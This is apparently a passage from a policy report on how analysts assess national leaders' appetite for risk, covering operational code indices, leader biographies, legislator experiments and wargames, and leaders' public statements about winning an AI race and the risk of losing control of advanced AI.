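Operational code analysis studies a leader's beliefs about politics and about which methods work, and it does include an index of risk orientation. Walker, Schafer and Young set out the modern procedure in 1998, with Carter as their example. The coder takes each verb in a speech, notes whether the speaker's own side or someone else is acting, and puts the act into one of six categories. These sentences are invented:

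| Sentence | Who acts | Category | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have closed the strait to their ships." | Self | Punish | −3 |
| "We will answer any attack." | Self | Threaten | −2 |
| "We reject their demands." | Self | Oppose | −1 |
| "We support a ceasefire." | Self | Support | +1 |
| "We will send aid." | Self | Promise | +2 |
| "We have released the prisoners." | Self | Reward | +3 |
| "They have shelled our border posts." | Other | Punish | −3 |

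The average value of the leader's own acts shows how cooperative or hostile his approach is. The risk index uses only how those acts are spread over the six categories. If p is the share of acts in each category, and Σp² is the sum of the squared shares, then:

Risk orientation = 1 − (6/5) × (1 − Σp²)

The index is 0 for a leader who uses all six kinds of act equally often and 1 for a leader who uses only one. The idea is that a leader who relies on a single tactic is taking more risk than one who hedges by varying his tactics.

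The index gives some odd results. A leader who supports peace in nine sentences out of ten and promises aid in the tenth scores 0.78, which counts as risk-acceptant. A leader who divides his sentences evenly among all the tactics, using a third of them to punish or threaten others, scores 0. The index measures variety of tactics, not how large a chance of catastrophe a leader would accept.

Both methods also assume that public words reveal private beliefs. Mao spoke more lightly of nuclear war to a large audience than to Nehru, while Castro was harsher in private than in his letter to Khrushchev. Coding their formal texts would have made Mao look too reckless and Castro too cautious.

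### Language models as coders

For decades, software has coded speeches by looking up words and phrases in dictionaries. Language models can read a sentence in context, which should help with operational codes, because confusing the attacker with the victim reverses a sentence's meaning. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) reports that older models often made this mistake. For example, when a phrase said a ruling party "suffocates the opposition-governed cities", they labelled the opposition as the attacker. Leading open-weight models had largely stopped making this mistake by 2026. The study withholds the speaker's name and party from the model because they could bias its answers, although including them might improve extraction.

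Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025) tried to infer personality itself from German-speaking politicians' parliamentary speeches, social media posts and broadcast interviews. They looked for signs of agency (roughly, assertiveness and drive) and communion (warmth and concern for others). They compared several automated methods against hand-coded sentences, some with only strong signs of a trait and some with weak ones too. They then applied the best-performing model, DeepSeek-V3, to 15,000 randomly chosen sentences. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) re-examines their work with multiverse analysis, which repeats a study under many reasonable choices of method to see whether the result changes.

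Neither project measures appetite for risk, and both check a model's scores against those of people who read the same text. Agreement shows that the model can replace a human coder, but not that the coder was right about the politician. Testing that would require comparing the scores with what politicians later did, which is hard to do fairly for famous leaders. A model may rate Vladimir Putin's 2021 speeches as reckless because its training data includes his invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

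### What a leader's past predicts

Biographical statistics avoid the problem of insincere speech, since a leader cannot easily change his past. *Why Leaders Fight* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015) uses a dataset on the military service, education, family and earlier careers of more than 2,400 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. A related paper, *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2012), gives the main results in detail. It estimates each leader's chance of starting a militarized dispute in a given year. Such a dispute can be anything from a threat of force to a war.

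| Background | Yearly chance of starting a dispute |
|---|---|
| All leaders (baseline) | 12% |
| No military service | 12% |
| Combat experience | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel, and military service without combat | 24% |

Horowitz and Stam expected this pattern. They argue that military service makes force familiar and combat teaches its costs, so leaders who served without seeing combat are the most inclined to use force. Rebels have usually chosen to risk prison or death, and those who reach office have seen the gamble succeed. Leaders who had served without combat were also more likely to start wars, but the evidence is too weak to show whether former rebels were.

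Autocracy strengthens some of these effects. In the harshest autocracies, military service without combat adds about 15 percentage points to the yearly chance of a dispute, compared with about one point elsewhere. Combat experience adds about eight points in those autocracies. Xi Jinping would probably count as having served without combat, since he spent about three years in uniform around 1980 as secretary to a senior defense official and never fought. But three years of office work probably taught him little about force, and the category also includes Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush, whose service was very different from his. Donald Trump has neither military service nor a rebel past.

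The evidence on age is mixed. Serwer's review *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War* (2016) reports the book's finding that older leaders take greater risks, especially in democracies. In Horowitz and Stam's paper, ten extra years of age raise a leader's odds of starting a dispute by only about 12%, an estimate that barely passes the loosest usual test of statistical significance. Age has no clear effect on starting wars in that paper.

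Serwer finds the book's evidence persuasive on the whole but points out that, according to its data, Croatia's Franjo Tudjman was to blame for starting the Bosnian war and Serbia's Slobodan Milosevic largely was not. He also mentions José Figueres Ferrer of Costa Rica, who had the background of a risk-taker and abolished the army. Abolishing an army may itself be a risk, but if that and starting a war both count as evidence that a leader is bold, his neighbors cannot predict what he will do from knowing that he is bold.

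The closest precedent for deciding to build superintelligence may be deciding to build nuclear weapons, which is also expensive, slow and likely to provoke rivals. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) studied 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000 and found that former rebels were 542% more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons, after allowing for alliances, wealth, recent civil war and other differences. In *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015), the same researchers' model gives Ukraine a 9% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in 1994 under its actual president, Leonid Kuchma, and a 38% chance under an otherwise identical former rebel.

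Fuhrmann and Horowitz offer two explanations. Former rebels may tolerate more risk, but they may also care more about national independence and distrust allies' promises to protect them. Charles de Gaulle, whom they count as a rebel because he defied France's wartime government, wanted a French bomb largely so that France would not depend on the United States. A leader like him might insist on a national superintelligence project for the same reason and still be quite afraid of losing control of it.

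The effect is also much larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Leaders were pursuing nuclear weapons in only 3.1% of the years in the sample. In the 1980s, the figure was 8.4% for former rebels and 2.2% for others, so even former rebels were usually not pursuing them.

### A lasting trait or a response to circumstances

Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016) write in *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?* that life experiences "profoundly shape the risk profile" of national leaders. Their statistics suggest that circumstances matter about as much. In Horowitz and Stam's main model, having been a rebel raises a leader's odds of starting a dispute by about 62%. A challenge from another state in the previous five years raises the odds by about 66%, whoever is in charge.

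Rolison notes that ordinary people describe their own appetite for risk consistently over time, but that tests of behavior agree poorly with one another and give different results when repeated. In *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) measured risk-taking separately in five areas: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The same person could be bold in one area and timid in another. These differences came more from how dangerous or rewarding people thought an activity was than from how they felt about danger they recognized.

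An analyst can therefore learn little about what a leader would do with a dangerous AI system from his love of fast cars or risky investments. A leader who seems willing to take big risks may also simply think the danger is small.

The best way to tell whether a leader's risk-taking comes from his temperament or his circumstances is to compare his decisions in different situations. If he gambled when his country and his own position were secure, temperament is the more likely cause. If he gambled only after a setback, prospect theory or fear of losing office may explain it, and he could become cautious again once the pressure eased. Few leaders have faced enough comparable decisions for this to work well, and being in power can change a leader, as Post's staff saw with Sadat. Post thought that a leader's drive to act was strongest when his psychological and political needs coincided, so a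 profile that leaves out his circumstances will miss much of his motivation.

### Two surprises, sixty years apart

On 19 September 1962 American intelligence agencies formally estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They wrote that doing so would show "a far greater willingness to increase the level of risk" than Moscow had shown before. The missiles were already arriving, and a spy plane photographed them on 14 October.

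Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible for the estimate, defended its work in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). Among more than a thousand reports, the CIA's inspector general found only eight that could be related to the missiles, and none had reached the analysts in time. The analysts therefore relied on past Soviet behavior, which had been cautious. They also assumed, as Kent says analysts usually do, that a foreign leader is sane, consults advisers, understands his country's interests and is well informed. Kent concluded that they missed the decision to put missiles in Cuba because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

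Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, replies that Kent's analysts had in effect imagined a Western leader who spoke Russian. They assumed that Khrushchev understood how angry Americans were about Cuba, and apparently never checked. Khrushchev thought that once the missiles were ready, they would stop the United States from acting. He was also very worried about losing Cuba to an American invasion, so he may have been in a loss frame while the analysts judged him by his conduct in less threatening crises. CIA director John McCone had said in August that the Soviets would take the risk. He was right, but some participants recalled that his arguments were unconvincing, and the agencies had no way of knowing beforehand that his hunch was better than theirs.

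Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain had much better evidence. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), based on more than a hundred interviews, describes how the two countries learned the Kremlin's war plans in detail while other European services refused to believe it would carry them out. NDU Press (2023) recounts that Washington released intelligence to persuade its allies. General Thierry Burkhard, then France's chief of defense staff, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be monstrously costly and thought Russia had other options.

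French analysts correctly expected Russia to suffer heavy losses if it invaded Ukraine, but they wrongly concluded that Putin would not invade. The CIA and MI6 predicted the invasion but expected a quick Russian victory. Putin seems to have expected one too, so the invasion is not clear proof that he would knowingly accept a large chance of disaster. He may have been one of the leaders who think the danger is small. The American and British analysts foresaw the attack because they knew his plans, without needing a correct theory of his temperament. A government worried about a rival's AI project would likewise learn more from the project's internal safety reports and schedules than from studying the rival leader's childhood.

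Heads of government and their analysts often trust different kinds of evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compares how British and American leaders and their intelligence services judged Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. The services concentrated on military capabilities, while the leaders gave great weight to personal meetings. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Ronald Reagan also grew more trusting through his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, but his trust was justified. Both men relied on vivid impressions, and neither could have known from the strength of his impression whether it was accurate.

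### Most leaders flagged as reckless are not

Even a fairly accurate profile will raise many false alarms if reckless leaders are rare. Suppose that 5% of leaders are reckless, and that a profile correctly classifies 80% of reckless leaders and 80% of the rest. Among 1,000 leaders, 50 are reckless, and the profile flags 40 of them. It also wrongly flags 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 flagged leaders, or about 17%, are therefore reckless.

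| Accuracy of the profile | Share of flagged leaders who are reckless | Share of unflagged leaders who are reckless |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 84% | 0.05% |

Both starting figures are guesses. If 20% of leaders were reckless, perhaps because timid people seldom win power struggles, half of the leaders flagged by a profile with 80% accuracy would be reckless. If only 1% of leaders were reckless, 4% of those flagged would be. A second flag from an independent profile would raise the probability from 17% to about 46%. But two teams that read the same speeches and interview the same diplomats are likely to make the same mistakes.

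A 17% chance is still more than three times the starting figure, and whether it justifies a precaution depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. At 80% accuracy, there are 4.75 false alarms for every correct one, so a precaution against flagged leaders is worthwhile if being unprepared for a reckless leader would do more than 4.75 times as much harm as taking the precaution needlessly. Among leaders who aren't flagged, there are 76 harmless ones for every reckless one. If being unprepared would do more than 76 times as much harm, the precaution is worth taking against every leader, and the profile makes no difference to the decision.

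Cheap safeguards against a rival's loss of control over AI probably pass that higher test. Bombing the rival's datacenters based on a profile is much harder to justify, because the attack could start a war and, five times out of six, the leader would not have been reckless. Kent rejected worst-case estimates for a similar reason, warning that policymakers would either stop listening or be frightened into a drastically wrong decision. Treating a cautious leader as reckless can also make him more dangerous, since threats and sabotage may convince him that he is losing and has to gamble.

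## Experiments and wargames with decision-makers

Experiments on legislators and civil servants can show whether people who hold power respond to losses and past investments the way other people do. Wargames come closer to a real crisis because players must decide together while an opponent reacts, but they are harder to control and repeat.

### Legislators and the loss frame

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same choices to citizens and serving legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One was the epidemic problem from the early research on prospect theory, which offers a choice between a sure result and a gamble. Half the participants read about lives saved and half about deaths. Weinberg (2022), in *Feelings of Trust, Distrust and Risky Decision-Making in Political Office*, ran a version of this problem with 128 members of the British,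 Canadian and South African parliaments. The table gives the share who chose the gamble. The figures for Sheffer's study come from its *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

| Participants | Lives saved | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 28% | 78% |
| 1,557 citizens of Belgium, Canada and Israel | 36% | 71% |
| 154 legislators from the same countries | 41% | 80% |
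| Legislators in Weinberg's study | 12% | 58% |

The wording changed legislators' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35, so legislators showed no sign of being less susceptible to framing. Legislators also gambled somewhat more often overall, but the margins of error overlap. Weinberg's participants were much more cautious in both versions, perhaps because they had been governing through the COVID-19 pandemic for ten months. One Canadian member explained, "I don't like to gamble with people's lives."

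Weinberg's other two scenarios are closer to the position of a leader whose country is falling behind. They changed the starting position but not the possible outcomes. In one, members had to decide whether to speak on television in favor of a new protest movement. The share who took the risk was 47% when their party was polling better than expected and 55% when it was polling worse. In the other, members voted on a risky economic package. The share who voted for it was 33% when unemployment and the budget deficit were better than expected and 38% when they were worse. Neither difference is statistically significant, but with about 60 members in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points. In the economic scenario, the party had also told members to vote against the package, and many gave that as their reason. Still, the results suggest that a disappointing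 position changes politicians' choices less than a change of wording does.

Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, found a similar pattern among 46 Dutch members of parliament. Members were more willing to gamble over losses than over gains in the epidemic problem, but Weinberg reports no significant effect in the scenarios about votes. When a decision affected both policy and votes, votes appeared to matter more to the members. A leader who thinks this way might see a rival's lead in AI as a loss only once it began to reduce the leader's support at home.

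The Dutch members departed from expected-value reasoning as prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. Fatas and colleagues (2007), in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, found much the same in 32 Spanish politicians, who were less cautious than students over gains and less reckless over losses. Vis and Stolwijk, in *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, add that the Dutch members were less prone than students to overweight small probabilities.

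That last difference could considerably change how much leaders fear losing control. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formulas, the cautious leader in the earlier example accepts a risk of up to about 1.5%. The same leader would accept up to about 5.5% if they felt losses just as strongly but gave every probability its true weight. Experienced politicians may therefore find a small chance of catastrophe less frightening than experiments on students imply.

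Vis and Stolwijk also gave a well-known puzzle to local politicians from 27 Dutch municipalities and to university students. They read a description of a woman that fits the stereotype of a feminist, then judged how likely she was to be a bank employee, a feminist, or both. Many politicians and students thought "both" was more likely than one of its parts, which is impossible, and students made this mistake only slightly more often. People who reason this way can find a detailed plan more convincing than a vague one, even though every added step is another chance to fail. If a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control has five steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the plan has only a 59% chance.

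### Continuing a project that has disappointed

In a second round, Sheffer and colleagues asked 382 legislators and more than 4,400 citizens about a government loan program. The government had invested $500 million and expected to get it all back, but after five years it was short by either $50 million or $200 million. The department in charge asked for another $100 million, projecting that it would recover both the new money and the shortfall. Of the legislators, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of the citizens. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are more likely than citizens to escalate their commitment after a loss.

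This may not be the sunk-cost error, which means continuing because of money that can't be recovered. If the department's projection was right, spending $100 million would bring in $150 million or $300 million, and a legislator who ignored the past would vote yes. A larger shortfall should also make people who commit the error more eager to continue, but support among legislators was 86% after the small shortfall and 81% after the large one, a difference that could be chance. The experiment does show that most legislators accepted an optimistic forecast from a department whose last forecast had been wrong. The head of a troubled AI project would probably offer a similar forecast, so the legislators' acceptance is worrying whether or not sunk costs explain it.

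Half of the participants read a version set a month before an election, with reporters asking how they would vote. Legislators' support was 81% in that version and 86% in the other, again too small a difference to suggest that imagined publicity weakened or strengthened their support for the program.

Sheffer and colleagues also found that legislators are more likely than citizens to stick with a policy presented as the status quo. For AI, this tendency would favor restraint if a moratorium were already in force, but continued development if a national project were already under way.

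### How far elites differ from the public

In the broadest comparison of political elites and ordinary people, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 experimental effects from 26 studies that had each run the same experiment on both. After he corrected for the number of tests, the groups differed significantly in only 19 cases, or about 12%.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirm the calculation but doubt how informative it is. They set aside 23 effects that were not real tests of political decisions. Of the other 139, only 28 significantly changed what the public did and only 30 significantly changed what elites did. An experiment that affects neither group is very weak evidence about whether they think alike. The two groups differed in 43% of the 28 cases that affected the public and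 63% of the 30 that affected elites. Those percentages are probably too high, since a small sample of elites tends to produce a significant result when chance has exaggerated the effect, which also exaggerates the gap with the public. The 12% is probably too low. Framing is one of the better-tested cases, because the epidemic problem reliably affects both groups.

Experience may change other habits more than it changes framing. *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, 2013) reviewed 18 traits that could affect political decisions and found evidence of a difference between experienced and inexperienced people for only six. Experienced elites seem less averse to losses and better at anticipating an opponent, but more prone to overconfidence. Overconfidence is the most dangerous of these in an AI race, because even a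 leader with no taste for risk can take an enormous one by overrating the project's safety team.

Researchers often measure strategic reasoning with a number game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, and so to average 50, picks 33. Someone who expects the others to think that far picks 22, and perfectly rational players who knew that everyone else was perfectly rational would all pick 0. Hafner-Burton and her coauthors report that American business and political elites reason further ahead than other groups, mostly because nearly all of them reason at least one step ahead. A leader who stops after one step may see only that racing brings a lead, while one who goes further will ask how the rival will respond.

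*Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues, 2014) tested 92 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress, and 509 students. Participants chose how many countries to invite to trade negotiations and whether to join the resulting treaty. More patient people preferred larger agreements. Adding a way to punish violators made people more willing to join, but skill in strategic reasoning had twice as much effect. The elites and students showed similar patterns. Two presidents who feared losing control of AI equally could therefore disagree about joining the same treaty to pause its development.

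Elites may also refuse a bargain that benefits them. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) found that policy and business elites were more likely than students or the public to reject low offers, and that elites with more experience demanded even more. A country in second place might likewise reject a pause that made its position permanent, even though the pause would make it safer.

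Politicians report more willingness to take risks than the general public does. In *Reluctant to Reform?* (Thomas, Heß and Wagner, 2017), 175 members of the German parliament rated their willingness to take risks at 6.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 5.7 for 106 ministry officials and between 4.5 and 4.8 for the general public. Education and sex explain part of the gap, since men with university degrees averaged 5.4. But the politicians were rating ordinary risks, and how bold people say they are predicts little about how they would treat a danger to everyone.

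### The public in a deterrence crisis

A leader who threatens war to protect an ally has to consider how much danger the public will tolerate. Berejikian and Zwald (2020) tested whether wording alone can change that. They described several crises over an ally to Americans recruited online, who could support or reject military options. Describing the possible results of the same options differently changed how much risk people accepted and how willing they were to escalate. A government could use this to seek support for a dangerous AI project by describing the alternative as losing the country's lead.

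Berejikian and Zwald's experiment leaves out some features of a real crisis. The experimenters chose which reference point participants saw, whereas in politics rival parties compete to set it. The participants also had no responsibility for the result.

### Nuclear wargames

American officials have played nuclear wargames since the 1950s. Reid Pauly examined declassified records of 26 such games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies who had none. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot fully explain this reluctance, so the players must also have worried that using the weapons would damage their country's reputation, or doubted that it was useful or right. If so, leaders can be restrained by the consequences of their own act as well as by an enemy's response, as self-deterrence requires.

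The public appears less reluctant. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), described a war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60% of Americans approved of the bombing, even when it would kill two million civilians. Officials who spend days discussing a strike with colleagues may see objections that survey respondents miss, and may also know that historians will read the record.

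In 1983 the American government ran a wargame called Proud Prophet, in which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the country's top military officer took part. Paul Bracken, who also participated, writes in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that it escalated to a simulated nuclear exchange that killed half a billion people. The players did not intend this outcome. They followed the existing American strategy of limited nuclear strikes, which wrongly assumed that the other side would back down.

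Fred Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020) describes a wargame that two groups of senior officials played late in Barack Obama's presidency. In the scenario, Russia used a nuclear weapon during a war over the Baltic states. One group, the deputies, decided to respond without nuclear weapons. The other group, the cabinet members they reported to, later decided on a nuclear strike against Belarus, which had played no part in the attack. Both groups served the same president and had similar information. Two groups are too few to show why they disagreed, but their disagreement shows that a forecast based on a country's interests can be wrong about what its leaders will do.

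Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer made wargames more like experiments in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Their 580 players worked in teams, each leading a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret cyberweapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command, and whether its own command was vulnerable to a similar attack. Contrary to many theorists' fears, teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to strike first, though some gave subordinates or machines more power to launch. Teams with a cyberweapon were more dangerous because they trusted it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

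This is probably the most relevant nuclear result for an AI race. The players had a new technology that might not work, and confidence in it encouraged aggression more than fear of weakness did. A leader who believed a superintelligence would obey could make the same mistake.

Players also behave differently because they know it is a game. Some act as they think a president should, and others escalate to see what will happen or to avoid boredom. An American playing the Russian leader acts on American ideas about Russia. These habits can bias the results in either direction, so assuming that real leaders are always more cautious does not correct for them. Games played by language models do not measure how leaders behave, because a model's choices reflect its training and it has no office, country or life to lose.

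### From legislators to heads of government

The legislators in these studies all worked in democracies, and all but the South Africans and Israelis came from Western Europe or North America. Nobody has run such experiments on China's Politburo. Autocrats rise through a competition in which losing can mean prison, and this may favor either bold people or very careful ones. They also face fewer checks once in power. Thomas and colleagues suggest that democratic institutions restrain politicians who like risk, so a bold autocrat could do far more harm than an equally bold German legislator.

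Even in a democracy, most legislators never make a decision like a president's. They usually vote with their party and share responsibility with hundreds of others. Also, only 6% of British, 9% of South African and 15% of Canadian members replied to Weinberg's questionnaire, and those who did may differ from those who didn't.

Long service does not necessarily prepare a leader for superintelligence. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor describe Go experts who easily beat beginners at Go but only slightly outperformed them at a related game on the same board. They also argue that American officials signaled their resolve to North Korea more effectively in 2006 than in 2002 because by 2006 they had dealt with the country for years. No leader has comparable experience with an AI system that might escape control, and nobody could safely gain it by trial and error.

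Experiments compare averages, but the objection to self-deterrence is that a single leader who does not fear losing control could be enough to start a race. Suppose that one leader in fifty would accept a very large chance of catastrophe to gain supremacy. A study of 46 people, the size of Linde and Vis's, would have about a 39% chance of including no such person. If it did include one, the average would hardly change. Seven of the 59 legislators who read Weinberg's epidemic problem in terms of lives saved still chose the gamble, but one choice on a questionnaire cannot show whether any of them would take such a risk in office.

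The two options in the epidemic problem have the same expected number of deaths, so the problem measures whether people prefer a certain outcome or a gamble when neither is better on average. It doesn't measure whether they would accept a 5% or a 50% chance of catastrophe in return for a large enough prize.

### Games about advanced AI

The best-known AI wargame is *Intelligence Rising*, in which players run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues summarize 43 games played over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between players often made the game world less stable. Players also reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. Theft of AI systems or an unexpected crisis could quickly change the balance of power.

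These findings agree with the formal models in which restraint is possible but fragile. However, they come from the facilitators' experience of running the games, not from controlled comparisons. The designers also built the dangers of a race into the rules, and people who volunteer for such a game may already be worried about AI. The games are a better guide to how a race might unfold than to how much danger a head of government would accept.

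RAND has run exercises on advanced AI under the name *Infinite Potential*. In a scenario called *Robot Insurgency*, participants play senior American officials who must respond to cyberattacks that may come from AI agents nobody controls. They have to act before they know whether a foreign government or the AI itself is responsible. The exercise can reveal gaps in a government's emergency plans, but it begins after the choice that self-deterrence is supposed to influence.

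No published experiment as of December 2026 appears to have asked officials how large a risk of losing control they would accept. Researchers could offer former ministers and generals a project with a 1% chance of losing control, then 5%, 10% and 20%, and record where each refused. They could tell some participants that the rival had paused and others that it was about to finish. Tan's model predicts that this would greatly change the answers, because a state's own pause prevents nothing if the rival goes ahead. Researchers should also ask how likely participants themselves think loss of control is, to distinguish those who accept the danger from those who don't believe in it.

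Getting honest answers would be harder. An official who would accept a 20% risk has good reason to say 1%. Survey researchers sometimes address this by asking people only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half the participants see one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with it without revealing any individual's answer. But if people's totals typically vary by about one statement, estimating the share who would accept the risk to within five percentage points would take about 6,000 participants, far more senior officials than anyone is likely to recruit.

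## What national leaders say about winning AI

Officials have good reason to hide how large a risk they would accept, but heads of government regularly talk about AI in public, and their words are often the best evidence a rival has. Their statements differ in whether the speaker seeks lasting supremacy over other states or only a lead in markets, standards and military equipment. They also differ in whether the speaker admits that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether the speaker accepts that risk in order to win. A leader who publicly sought lasting supremacy, admitted the risk and accepted it would be telling the world that fear of losing control will not stop him.

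### Putin's lesson to schoolchildren

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told pupils in Yaroslavl that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". GantNews reports that he also mentioned threats that are hard to foresee and said it would be better if no single "pair of hands" gained a monopoly. He promised that if Russia took the lead, it would share the technology as it shares its nuclear technology.

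Putin described AI as a route to world supremacy, but he also said nobody should have that supremacy. He was speaking at a televised lesson about choosing a career and trying to interest teenagers in science. In his opening remarks, published in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he talked about "competitors" and said he did not mean enemies. He also admitted that some countries had far more people and better technology than Russia.

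A country that is unlikely to win can easily promise to share. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, as of May 2025. China had 15%, and all other countries, including Russia, made up the remaining 10%. Putin's sentence is therefore better evidence of how a leader may see the prize than of Russia's ability to win it.

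### The American aim of dominance

Rendall and colleagues recount that in November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, by which it meant systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The recommendation included long government contracts for AI companies but nothing about the chance of losing control of such systems. President Trump later compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but that program was a plan for using AI on federal scientific data.

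The Trump administration's usual word for winning is "dominance". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. According to the White House's *AI Action Plan* page, winning matters because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. That is a more modest goal than a decisive strategic advantage, since a country can set global standards without being able to disarm its rivals.

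The plan also quotes Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, which a reader in Beijing could fairly take to mean more than market share. The plan acknowledges some danger but does not discuss extinction. It describes the workings of AI systems as poorly understood, and it calls for research on how to control them and for government tests of whether new models could help people build weapons or attack computer networks.

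Two other American officials have come closer to accepting the risk. In a May 2025 interview with The New York Times, Vice President JD Vance said he had read a forecast in which AI escapes human control, and that he worried about such things. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. The players in Tan's model reason in much the same way, but Vance left the question open.

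On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent commanders a strategy on "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", which the Department of War (2026) released. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his instruction to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Taken alone, this sentence is the closest any senior official has come to accepting the risk of losing control of AI in order to win. Its meaning is less clear in context. "Alignment" can mean that an AI system does what people intend, but it can also mean agreement between offices, and the previous sentence is about learning speed and adoption rates. The strategy concerns putting AI into weapons, planning and simulations. A misaligned targeting system could kill many people, but that is a much smaller danger than a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

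Still, the memo is stronger evidence than a speech would be under the tests applied earlier to Mao and Castro, because Hegseth was writing to subordinates who had to act on it. He also did what he said. According to Air University, he named testing and evaluation among the "barriers" that the department was "blowing up". A critic writing for Inkstick objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts AI rather than by whether the AI works. This shows that Hegseth has a high tolerance for accidents with military AI, but he has not said whether he would accept a 10% chance of human extinction.

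### Trump and the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump replied the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said "we can put guardrails" but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins".

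Trump soon repeated the slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that he called the proposed slowdown a plot in China's favor.

Trump has never made clear what winning at AI would bring, which could be anything from exports to world rule. His remarks about the danger are more informative. He said the feared events would not happen. If he meant it, he thinks the danger is small and is not knowingly accepting a great risk, though a leader who had privately accepted the risk might say the same.

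Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was more careful. He told people not to panic, and he wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but without losing America's edge over China. He did not say which should take priority if the country could not have both.

There is some reason to think Trump sincerely wants to win. Superville and Tang write that he kept supporting new data centers in an election year when both Republicans and Democrats were distancing themselves from them. This put him at some political disadvantage, so it is better evidence of his sincerity than a slogan. It shows that he values the lead, but not how much danger he would accept to keep it.

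Trump has described the US lead in AI inconsistently. In November 2025, Singh of Reuters reported, he said that China would "easily catch us" unless a single federal standard replaced the states' AI laws. Two months later he said the United States was leading "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated this half true because American chips are far ahead but Chinese models are only a few months behind. Both claims served the same policy of light regulation. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner has a selfish reason to be careful. Trump treats being in front as a reason to keep going, which suggests either that he thinks the lead is fragile or that he sees little need for care.

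### Xi's speeches and Chinese plans

In July 2017, a few weeks before Putin's lesson, China's State Council published a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. A later plan, "AI Plus", issued in August 2025, is mostly about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, and aims for 90% adoption of some kinds of AI product by 2030. Neither plan sets superintelligence as a goal.

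At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in chips and software, and said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He also wanted early warning and emergency response systems, and AI that stays safe, reliable and controllable. In November 2024, he and President Biden had agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

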